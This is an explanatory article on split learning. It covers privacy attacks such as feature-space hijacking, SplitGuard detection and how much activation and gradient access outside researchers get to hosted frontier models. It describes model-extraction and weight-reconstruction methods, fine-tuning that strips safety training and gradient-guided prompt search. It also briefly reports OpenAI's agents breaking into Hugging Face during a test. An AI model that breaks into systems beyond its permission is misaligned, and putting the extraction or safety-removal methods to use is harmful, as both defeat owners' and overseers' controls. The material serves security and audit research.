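# Split learning attacks and what they show about research access to hosted frontier models

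## What is split learning, and what crosses between the parties?

Split learning trains one neural network whose layers are held by different parties. In the basic form, a client, such as a hospital, holds the data and the first few layers, and a server holds the rest. The two exchange numbers computed inside the network, and the raw records never leave the client. Its inventors claimed that the server would not see the data and that neither side would see the other's layers. Researchers have since attacked both claims. The claim about layers also bears on the newer question of how much of a model's inner workings a company can show outside researchers without giving the model away.

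### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a function built from simpler functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a fixed operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. Anyone who has a network's weights and its layout (the architecture) can run the network. The numbers a layer outputs for a particular input are its activations. For a photograph, the input numbers are pixel values and the final output might be ten scores, one for each category of object.

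Training uses examples with known answers, called labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label as a single number, the loss. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to calculate each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next examples.

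In backpropagation, a party can compute the gradients for a layer's weights from the layer's input, its weights and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. It doesn't need to know how the later layers produced that last gradient. Split learning therefore lets two parties divide a network between any two layers and train it by passing activations forward and gradients back across the cut.

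### Why hospitals and others wanted it

*Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) was motivated by health care and finance, where institutions often have too few labelled records and too little computing power to train a large network alone, and privacy obligations stop them from pooling their data. One of the paper's experiments illustrates the benefit of pooling. Gupta and Raskar divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, among ten parties. Training a network on all ten shares instead of one raised its accuracy on the test images from 72.53% to 92.45%.

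*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) made the medical case in more detail. Limited patient consent, lack of trust and HIPAA, the United States law on health records, all keep institutions from sharing data. Its example is a diagnostic model that needs pathology results from one institution and radiology images from another.

Federated learning, an earlier alternative to split learning, has each client download the whole network, train it on local data and send the changes back to a server, which averages them. This is a lot of computation for a small clinic, and every client ends up with the full model. In a comparison with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues reported 29.4 teraflops of computation per client for federated learning and 0.1548 for split learning. Split learning needed twice the bandwidth of federated learning with 100 clients, but half as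 much with 500.

### One training step, message by message

In a simple example, the network has two layers with one weight each and no other operations. The client holds the input 2 and the weight 3, and the server holds the weight 0.5. The label is 5, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. The steps follow the order in Gupta and Raskar's algorithm.

1. The client multiplies its input by its weight and gets 2 × 3 = 6. This is the activation at the cut layer, the last layer computed before anything crosses to the other party.
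2. The client sends the activation 6 and the label 5 to the server. The split-learning literature calls activations sent in this way "smashed data".
3. The server computes the output, 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the loss, (3 − 5)² = 4.
4. The server works backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Multiplied by the activation 6, this gives −24, the gradient for the server's own weight. Multiplied by the weight 0.5, it gives −2, the gradient with respect to the activation.
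5. The server sends −2 to the client. This is the returned gradient.
6. The client multiplies −2 by its input 2 and gets −4, the gradient for its own weight.

Both weight gradients are negative, so each party raises its weight to reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the client's weight goes from 3 to 3.04 and the server's from 0.5 to 0.74. The same input then produces about 4.5 instead of 3, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.25.

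A single machine holding both weights would have computed the same numbers, because the split changes only where each multiplication happens. Gupta and Raskar checked this on real networks. On CIFAR-10, the split version reached 92.43% accuracy and the undivided one reached 92.45%.

In practice the activation is a long vector, and the exchange happens for every example on every pass through the data. The CIFAR-10 run used 50,000 training images and 200 passes, so the client sent the server about ten million activations and received about ten million gradients. When there are several clients, they take turns, and each starts with the client-side weights the previous one left. Every client therefore knows the first layers the others are using.

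### The privacy claims and the arguments for them

The claim that the data are safe rests roughly on the intuition that a server receiving a 6 cannot tell whether it came from 2 × 3 or from 4 × 1.5. From the beginning, split learning was also meant to protect the server's layers. One of Gupta and Raskar's requirements is that the server keeps part of the weights needed to run the finished network. Vepakomma and colleagues also promised that institutions would share neither raw data nor model details.

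The supporting arguments were weak. Gupta and Raskar left a rigorous security analysis out of scope and offered a counting argument about the client's weights. If the client's part contains a fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) with N outputs, those outputs can be arranged in N! orders without changing what the network computes. With 4,096 outputs and one order tested per second, a server would need longer than the age of the universe to try them all. But all these orders work equally well, so they increase the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. An attacker can also fit a substitute for the client's layers by ordinary training, without listing any orders.

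In *SplitFed*, Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) extended the claim to the server's side of the cut. They thought a server was highly unlikely to infer the client's weights and data if the client's fully connected layers were large enough, but conceded that the risk could be high for a small client network. They wrote that clients who see only returned gradients cannot infer the server's weights "due to the same reasons". They gave no separate argument for this, although gradients and activations carry quite different information.

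Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, rejected this reasoning as security through obscurity. They objected mainly that the server supplies the gradients that train the client's layers, so a malicious server can steer those layers. Favourable assessments continued. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models in Health Informatics* (2023) credits split learning with a lower risk of inversion (rebuilding the inputs) and better protection of the model than federated learning. Federated learning is a weak standard for model protection, because it gives every client all the weights.

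### Variants

Later designs change who holds the labels, how many clients take part and whether any gradient comes back.

| Variant | Client to server | Server to client |
|---|---|---|
| Basic form | Activations and labels | Returned gradient |
| U-shaped (client keeps the labels) | Activations, then the gradient at the end of the server's layers | Activations from the server's last layer, then the returned gradient |
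| Vertical | Activations from several parties about the same people | A returned gradient for each party |
| Split federated | Activations, often with labels, from many clients at once | A returned gradient for each client; a second server sends averaged client layers |
| Split inference | Activations | A prediction and no gradient |

Labels can be as sensitive as the inputs. In medicine, for example, the label may be the diagnosis. In the U-shaped form, the client therefore holds the last layers as well as the first and computes the loss locally. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement, called no-label split learning, in which the server holds all the later layers. With this arrangement, the server in the worked example would send its output, 3, to the client, the client would return −4, and the server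 would multiply that by 0.5 and send back −2 as before.

Sometimes the server's side already holds the labels. For example, a bank that knows who defaulted might train a model with an online shop that knows what the same people bought. In this setup, called vertical federated learning or vertical split learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. Each party runs its own first layers, and the server combines the activations and runs the later layers. A client without labels receives gradients that depend on them, which could reveal labels the other party wants to keep private.

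Thapa and colleagues removed the waiting with split federated learning, in which all clients compute in parallel and send their activations to a main server. A second machine, the "fed server", averages the clients' layers and redistributes them. The two servers need to be separate, because one operator with access to both would have the whole network. Thapa and colleagues also proposed adding random noise to the clients' gradients and activations, which limits how much any single record can affect what leaves the client. The approach is still in use. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) includes it among the methods for medical imaging, with the caution that where the network is cut affects both performance and privacy.

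Split inference takes place after training. The client runs its layers on a new input, and the server finishes the computation. Neither party calculates a loss, so no gradients cross between them, but the activations still do, and they still depend on the input.

The most recent variant uses split learning to fine-tune language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical client as a company that cannot afford the hardware for a model with billions of weights and does not want to upload its documents. The client keeps a small part of the model, and the server runs the large middle section, or "trunk". The survey's pipeline has eleven steps: the core exchange already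 described, four more steps for the U-shaped form, and a last step that averages the clients' layers in federated versions.

Fine-tuning a language model differs from the older setting in two ways. First, the labels are the text itself, shifted by one position. For the sentence "The patient has diabetes", the model receives "The patient has" and the labels are "patient has diabetes". A server that receives the labels has all of the text except its first word, so Liu and colleagues consider it imperative to compute the loss on the client's side, even though the U-shaped form doubles the traffic. Second, fine-tuning begins with a trained model, whereas Gupta and Raskar had both parties begin with random weights. If the trained model is public, each party starts with a good guess at the other's layers.

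### What an attacker may want

*Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) identifies three things that can leak: inputs, labels, and the model's architecture and weights. Shabbir and colleagues divide the attacks into four families. Data reconstruction rebuilds the inputs, and label inference recovers the labels. Property inference looks for a single attribute of the data, such as a demographic characteristic. Model manipulation corrupts the network rather than extracting information from it.

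Neither scheme has an attack family whose final goal is to steal the server's layers. Khan and Michalas treat knowledge of the model mainly as a means to other attacks. Shabbir and colleagues place "functionality stealing", in which the server trains a stand-in for the client's layers, under data reconstruction, because the stand-in helps to rebuild the client's inputs. They also mention a client who copies the server's model, but again to recover other people's data. Researchers have mostly worried about patients' records and have paid less attention to protecting the server's weights, which was one of the original requirements.

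Both taxonomies also separate passive from active attackers. A passive attacker, also called semi-honest or honest-but-curious, follows the protocol and analyses what it receives. An active attacker departs from the protocol, for example by sending forged gradients or specially chosen activations. In the worked example, suppose the client knows that the server has a single weight *w* and uses a squared loss. If the client follows the protocol and sends 6, it can solve −2 = 2 × (6*w* − 5) × *w*, which leaves two candidates for *w*, 1/2 and 1/3. If it sends 0 instead, the returned gradient is −5, which equals −10*w*, so *w* must be 1/2. Real networks have far too many weights for this algebra, but an active attacker still has the advantage of choosing its queries.

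Khan and Michalas note that passive attacks are harder to detect, while active ones give the attacker more control. Defences have concentrated on passive attacks, and Shabbir and colleagues think this underestimates the real risk. They also warn that the risk can be overstated, because many published attacks assume that the attacker already has data resembling the victim's or knows the architecture on the other side of the cut. Whether an attacker would know the architecture depends on the deployment. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the server chooses the architecture and sends the client a description of its layers. In Pasquini and colleagues' version, the clients choose the architecture, and the server never learns what their part looks like.

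## How does a researcher querying a hosted model differ from a split-learning party?

A hosted model runs on its owner's machines, and everyone else uses it through an interface. Commercial interfaces to language models mostly take in text and return text, while a research interface provides more, such as activations, gradients or the use of a fine-tuned copy. The parties in split learning also exchange activations and gradients, so attacks on split learning may matter to the owner of a hosted model. In most of those attacks, though, the server tries to get the client's data. A researcher querying a hosted model is in the client's position, and the secret is the server's weights.

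### What research interfaces return

Suppose a company hosts the whole two-weight network from the worked example, with weights 3 and 0.5. A researcher sends the input 2 and the label 5. An ordinary interface would return only the output, 3. A research interface might also handle other requests.

| Request | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|
| Read the activation between the layers | 6 |
| Replace that activation with 10 | An output of 5 instead of 3 |
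| Gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, or the input | −2, or −6 |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the two weights | −4 and −24 |
| Fine-tune for one step of size 0.01 | Use of a network that outputs about 4.5; the company keeps the new weights |

Reading activations matters most in interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers, one of whom said that all interpretability techniques were based on activations. A common technique is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders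 to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for pandering in its answers. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently.

Editing activations helps a researcher establish what causes a model's output. In an ablation, the researcher sets part of an activation vector to zero or to its average and sees how the output changes. Bucknall and Trager point out that this can be useful even if the researcher never sees the original values. An interface could therefore allow edits without revealing activations.

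Gradients with respect to the input show which small changes would push the model towards a failure. Researchers use them to find images that fool a classifier. Text is harder, because a word can't change by a small amount, but gradients can still guide a search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Researchers can also use gradients directly on the activations, which vary smoothly. Auditors without gradients can estimate them from many queries, or develop an attack on a model they can download and then try it on the hosted one. Casper and colleagues regard many such methods as inefficient substitutes for real access.

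Gradients with respect to a model's weights determine how training would update those weights, but a researcher can ask to see the gradients without anyone applying the updates. Bucknall and Trager concluded that research on robustness (how well models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) depends on these gradients, although their review included only seven papers on the subject.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Some researchers also want to supply their own loss function so they can decide what training rewards.

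### A working example: NNsight and NDIF

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe a research interface they built for open-weight models, whose developers let others download the weights. NNsight is software on the researcher's own computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs experiments on them. A request goes through five steps.

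1. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python code, naming the points in the model to read or change. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It records the operations as an "intervention graph", which shows where each one takes a value from the model's computation and where it puts one back.
2. NNsight converts the graph to a standard text format and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the request to the machines that hold the chosen model. It spreads very large models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, over many processors. Each processor receives the whole graph but manages only a slice of the weights.
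4. The machines run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the marked points.
5. NDIF gathers the results and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the researcher gives a smaller Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers in a middle layer to 10. The edit reverses the meaning of the model's output, such as from "truth" to "lie". The same mechanism can also return gradients, change weights and run training loops.

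Petals, an earlier system, is closer to split learning. Volunteers' machines each run some of a model's layers, and a researcher who wants to edit an activation receives it, changes it locally and sends it back. In a comparison of such edits, NDIF was much faster because it runs them where the model is hosted, so the large vectors don't have to be sent to the researcher and back.

NDIF's safeguards keep one user's experiment from disturbing another's. Users work with a copy of the parameters, and their edits don't permanently change the shared model. The models are already open-weight, so secrecy is not the main concern. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their service gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They think companies could adopt the design and still keep their weights secret, but the paper's benchmarks measure speed, not how much the answers would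 reveal about the weights.

### Who has access to closed frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and many of them are closed. Their developers can study the internals with their own tools. Anthropic, for example, built an in-house system called Garçon for inspecting and modifying large models remotely. Outside researchers have had much less access. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety in April 2023 and found that 32 used models belonging to the researchers' own organisation, 22 used open models, and only 6, none of them about interpretability, relied on a hosted interface alone.

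In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Anthropic had run their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. The tests it described measured behaviour, such as how readily the models hallucinate and how easily their safeguards can be bypassed.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that outside evaluators often had only black-box access. They could send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but couldn't examine activations, gradients or weights. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

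The same code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access corresponds to what the code calls "best practice". They match grey-box access, which adds such things as output probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning, with "the state of the art". They match white-box access, which means full access to activations and gradients, with "more innovative" processes. On this reading, an evaluator who can request gradients has more access than the state of the art. Fine-tuning is more widely available than gradient access. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, and Microsoft's cloud service has offered fine-tuning for GPT-4o.

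OpenAI and Anthropic promised more access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic said "embedded evaluators" would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

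On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, while Anthropic's other evaluators had more limited access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), a Reuters story, lists model architecture among the things that remained off limits, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch, lists it among the details that Anthropic could ask METR to remove from its reports. The difference matters for security because an evaluator who never learns the architecture can't leak it.

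OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the company offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). METR may sample outputs from checkpoints of one large training run and read that run's records. Apollo gets selected models, training data and monitoring systems, but OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

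Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse model internals. It presumably reads activations, since most interpretability methods need them. Its announcement promises "deep access" but does not define the term, as Mother Jones complained. Mowshowitz and several researchers think the whole programme falls well short of what Altman promised, partly because it restricts which employees the assessors can talk to.

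None of these accounts of embedded evaluators mentions gradients or describes an interface through which an outside researcher can request activations from a closed frontier model. An embedded evaluator also poses a different risk from a remote user. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express, 2026) that the companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. With a remote interface, the owner depends much more on limiting what the interface returns.

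### The case for deeper access and the worry about weights

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because no auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the explanations often don't match the computation that produced the answers.

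Bucknall and Trager found that restricted access also affects which research gets done. Seven of their 12 interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said a lack of suitable access could decide whether they pursued a project. Some abilities appear only in the largest models, so anyone studying them needs those models. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of interpretability papers published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even after much better open models came out. They suspect this is partly because large models are difficult to run, which is an obstacle even when the models are open. A service like NDIF can help with that without anyone opening a closed model.

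*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Such access produces direct evidence of how a system behaves and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Bucknall and Trager's interviews partly support this view. In 2023, researchers could still do many useful evaluations with queries alone, and one of them doubted that any interpretability method was mature enough to support confident claims about safety. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed harmful capabilities that input-output testing had missed. These experiments are stronger evidence than opinions from 2023, though they don't establish that every audit needs gradients.

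With a hosted model, the worry is that an outsider could obtain the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying its owner and without the owner's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the riskiest kind, because activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps to recover some of its weights. They think owners can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers. This stops a researcher from copying the file, but not from trying to work out the weights from what the server returns.

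Casper and colleagues write that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, while sharing the products of weights and the activations they multiply may reveal the weights. In the two-weight network, someone who sees 6 enter the second layer and 3 come out can divide 3 by 6 to get the layer's weight, 0.5. Casper and colleagues consider it an open research problem to design an interface that is secure and still flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

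Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could hide a model's internal details. One thought researchers could trace which parts of a model cause a behaviour without seeing exact activations or weights. Another expected that any such service would reveal the number and sizes of the model's components. Bucknall and Trager recommend a cautious set of core features: output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, information about the model, and related models of different sizes. The set does not include activations or gradients. They would reserve more sensitive access for trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements.

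Under other proposals, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and have the owner run them on the real one, or work in a secure room on the owner's premises. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede evaluations that are critical for safety.

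### Seven points of comparison

| | Typical attack on split learning | Researcher attacking a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The server | The researcher, or someone using the researcher's account |
| What is secret | The client's inputs or labels | The owner's weights |
| Who chooses the inputs | The client, from its own data | The researcher |
| Who controls the updates | Each party updates its own layers, using gradients that pass through the server | The owner |
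| Whether the weights stay fixed | They change at every training step | They stay the same until the owner changes the version |
| What the attacker already holds | The server's layers | Usually none of the model |
| What the attacker receives | Activations, often with labels | Text, and possibly probabilities, activations or gradients |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models that companies offer as services, and the same reversal appears in that literature. Work on private computation assumes a curious provider, while work on model stealing assumes a malicious user, with the provider as the victim. Most split-learning attacks belong to the first group. In the worked example, a curious server receives 6 and tries to find the client's input, 2. A researcher chose the input, so an attack that only rebuilds inputs would tell them nothing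 new. They would be trying to find the weights, 3 and 0.5.

Users of a hosted model normally choose their own inputs. A split-learning client that sends made-up activations instead of ones computed from its data has broken the protocol, but a researcher who sends strange inputs may just be running an experiment. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who designs prompts, collects the answers within a query budget and trains a copy on them. If the interface also allows edits to activations, the attacker can choose vectors that no text would produce.

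Control over updates matters because a malicious split-learning server can steer the client's layers with false gradients. A researcher holds no layers for the owner to steer and can't directly update the owner's weights. The nearest equivalent is fine-tuning, where the researcher supplies examples and the owner's machines compute the changes. Zhou and colleagues treat fine-tuning customers as a separate class of attacker, whose typical aim is to remove a model's safety training or implant a behaviour.

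In split learning, the server's weights change during training. In the worked example, the server's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.74 in a single step, so the gradients returned before and after that step depend on different values of the weight. A hosted model can answer any number of queries with the same weights. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted old versions to remain available so that others could reproduce their results, but this would also give an attacker more time to attack the same weights. Fine-tuning adds a second set of weights that differs from the first because of data the researcher chose.

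A split-learning client holds the first layers of the network, and in the U-shaped form the last ones too. When the parties fine-tune a public language model, the client also starts with a good guess at the server's layers. A researcher querying a closed model normally has no weights and may not know the architecture, and a frontier model has a very large number of weights to recover. A related open-weight model might provide a starting point, but how close it is depends on how the owner trained the hosted model.

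The last difference is in what each party receives. Zhou and colleagues list the outputs that reach a client of a hosted language model as tokens, log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens), embeddings (vectors that represent pieces of text) and response times. The list includes neither gradients nor the activations of every layer. In basic split learning, the client receives a gradient, but only at the cut. A research interface could return activations and gradients from any layer, including the gradients for the weights. In the worked example, the server computes a gradient of −24 for its own weight, which none of the split-learning variants sends to the client.

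## How can a malicious server take over a client's layers?

A split-learning client can't check the gradients it receives, because it doesn't hold the layers that supposedly produced them. Pasquini and colleagues exploited this in the feature-space hijacking attack, in which the server abandons the agreed task and trains the client's layers to produce activations it can decode.

### A hijack with one weight

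In the worked example, the client holds the input 2 and the weight 3 and sends the activation 6. Suppose the server doesn't know the input or the weight, but has auxiliary data (data resembling the client's) with inputs between 1 and 3. If the client's weight were 1, its activations would equal its inputs, and the server could read the inputs directly. Because 6 is above the expected range, the server ignores the label and returns a gradient of 5 instead of the correct gradient of −2. The client multiplies 5 by its input, gets 10 and, with a step size of 0.01, lowers its weight from 3 to 2.9. After enough rounds, the activations lie between 1 and 3, the weight is close to 1, and each activation is roughly the input that produced it.

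The server never sees an input next to its activation, so it has matched only the overall spread of values. If the inputs were spread evenly around zero, a weight of −1 would produce the same spread, and the server would read every input with the wrong sign.

### The attacker's three networks

In the full attack, the server doesn't know the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. It needs unlabelled auxiliary data of the same kind as the client's, such as faces if the client trains on faces, but none of the client's own records. The server uses this data to train three networks:

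- an encoder, *E*, which turns an input into a vector the same size as the client's activations;
- a decoder, *E*⁻¹, which turns such a vector back into an input;
- a discriminator, *D*, which takes a vector and outputs the probability that it came from *E* and not from the client's layers, *f*.

Each network has its own loss, and the server also creates a new loss for the client. In the table, *a* is an auxiliary input and *x* is a private input.

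| What learns | Loss | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| *E* and *E*⁻¹ | Mean squared difference between *E*⁻¹(*E*(*a*)) and *a* | The decoder undoes the encoder |
| *D* | log(1 − *D*(*E*(*a*))) + log *D*(*f*(*x*)) | *D* tells the two sources apart |
| The client's *f* | log(1 − *D*(*f*(*x*))) | The client's activations pass for the encoder's |

The attack has two phases. The setup phase repeats the following steps.

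1. The client sends its activations, *f*(*x*), as usual.
2. The server trains the encoder and decoder on a batch of auxiliary data.
3. The server trains the discriminator on the encoder's vectors and the client's activations.
4. The server calculates the client's new loss and works backwards through the discriminator to get the gradient with respect to the activations. It sends this forged gradient to the client.
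5. The client updates its layers.

If the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.1 that the client's activations came from the encoder, the client's loss is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the probability is 0.9, the loss falls to log 0.1, or about −2.3. Because training minimizes this loss, each update pushes the client's layers towards activations that the discriminator classifies as the encoder's.

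The inference phase begins when the client's activations are hard to tell apart from the outputs of the server's encoder *E*. The server then runs its decoder *E*⁻¹ on the client's activations *f*(*x*), which gives it an approximate copy of the client's input *x*.

The server can't see the private inputs, so it can't train *f* to give the same output as *E* for each one. Pasquini and colleagues therefore settled for matching the two sets of vectors as a whole, as in the one-weight example. They made the encoder shallow to give the client's layers a simple target, and the discriminator deep so that it could detect small differences. In practice they replaced the logarithmic losses with a related version, the Wasserstein loss, which made training more stable.

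Keeping the labels private doesn't stop the attack. In the U-shaped form of split learning, the server can send made-up vectors to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back and send a forged one to the first layers. The attack also works on split federated learning, where the larger batches may help the discriminator. The number of clients doesn't affect how well the attack works. Because each client's activations arrive separately, the server knows whose record it has rebuilt.

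### What the attack recovered

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). For each collection, the client trained on the training images and the server used the validation images as auxiliary data. The attack needed about 1,000 setup iterations to produce accurate reconstructions on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about 2,000 on Omniglot and about 3,000 on CelebA.

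The reconstruction error was the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. Cutting the network at four different depths made a negligible difference to the final error, although deeper cuts slowed the attack. Giving the client more layers, which had been the usual advice, therefore doesn't help much when the server controls what those layers learn. The server can also prolong training if it needs more iterations, because the clients rely on its reports of how well the model is doing.

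Validation images from the same collection are nearly ideal auxiliary data, so the researchers also tried worse matches. They attacked CelebA using UTKFace, a collection of faces with a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, as auxiliary data, and the error barely changed. In the reverse test, with only CelebA as auxiliary data, the server rebuilt UTKFace's pictures of infants, even though CelebA contains none.

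Another test removed one digit at a time from the auxiliary MNIST data and ran the setup for 15,000 iterations. The server could still rebuild the missing digit with slightly higher error, though zero was noticeably harder. The most demanding test used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, with auxiliary data covering only ten of them. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but were still recognisable. The attack also succeeded on a private collection of 10,015 skin-lesion photographs, using 900 auxiliary images.

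A poor match between the auxiliary data and the client's data can mislead the attacker. In a later experiment, Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, removed bags from the auxiliary Fashion-MNIST data, and the attack rebuilt some of the client's bags as shoes. An attacker without the originals would have no obvious way to tell that these pictures were wrong. The attack works despite gaps in the auxiliary data when the missing items resemble the ones present. All of these tests used images.

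An attacker who wants only one attribute of each record can replace the decoder with a classifier. The server labels its auxiliary data with that attribute, then trains the encoder and a single-layer classifier together, so that the attribute is easy to read from the encoder's vectors. The rest of the attack stays the same. On CelebA and UTKFace, the attack classified faces as male or female with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer iterations than a full reconstruction. On the AT&T collection, which has ten photographs each of 40 people, it soon identified every person correctly. This version needs labelled auxiliary data, which may be harder to get than unlabelled pictures.

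### When the attacker is another client

Pasquini and colleagues also adapted an older attack on federated learning. In this attack, the server is honest and one client tries to learn what other clients' data look like. The attacker picks a class it has no examples of and trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce examples of that class. The adapted attack uses the U-shaped form of split learning and alternates between two kinds of step.

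In a generator step, the attacker sends generated images through the shared network with the target class as their label. It uses the returned gradients to update the generator so that the network classifies its images as that class with more confidence. In a poisoning step, the attacker gives generated images a dummy label and trains the shared network on them as usual. The network learns to separate the fakes from the real class, which gives the generator better guidance in later steps.

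The server's weights should not change during a generator step, but the attacking client can't stop the server from updating them. Instead, it makes the update tiny by shrinking the gradient it sends. In the worked example with private labels, the client sends −4, and the server calculates a gradient of −24 for its own weight and returns −2. If the client first multiplies −4 by 0.00001, the server calculates −0.00024 and returns −0.00002, which the client multiplies by 100,000 to recover −2. With a step size of 0.01, the server's weight moves by 0.0000024 instead of 0.24.

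A server could look for suspiciously small gradients, but examples that the network already classifies correctly also produce small gradients. With ten honest clients, one attacker and 10,000 iterations, the generator produced recognisable images of the target classes on MNIST and AT&T. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no measure of how closely they match real records.

The attack recovers typical members of a class, but the attacker doesn't learn which record belongs to which client. The harm to privacy depends on the class. A typical handwritten 3 reveals very little, but in the AT&T dataset each class is one person, so a typical example is a picture of that person's face.

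### Detecting a hijack

Pasquini and colleagues doubted that clients could detect hijacking. A client might watch whether the model's accuracy improves, but the server can train an honest network on the side and report its results instead. A client might also check whether its activations are still useful for the original task. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tested a version of this check with a server that trained on random labels. A simple classifier fitted to the client's activations reached 91.54% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 92.13% after honest training, so the check would have missed the problem.

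SplitGuard detects a hijacking server by relying on the fact that the hijacker's loss doesn't use the labels. From time to time, the client sends a batch with random labels. An honest server then returns gradients that push the client's layers in a different direction from usual and tend to be larger, while a hijacker returns the same kind of gradients as always. The client compares the angle and size of the gradients from random and ordinary batches, subtracts the difference it would expect between two random groups of ordinary gradients, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The client discards the updates from the random batches, and the test had no consistent effect on the model's accuracy.

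The detector has to work quickly because the hijacker needs only about 1,000 iterations, and one pass through MNIST in batches of 64 images takes 938. Erdoğan and colleagues therefore looked only at the first pass. They ran 100 hijacked and 100 honest training runs on each image dataset and flagged the server when scores fell below 0.9. SplitGuard detected every hijack, but its false positive rate depended on the task and on how long the client waited.

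| When the client raises the alarm | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One low score after an early point | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| Low average over the last 10 scores | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% |
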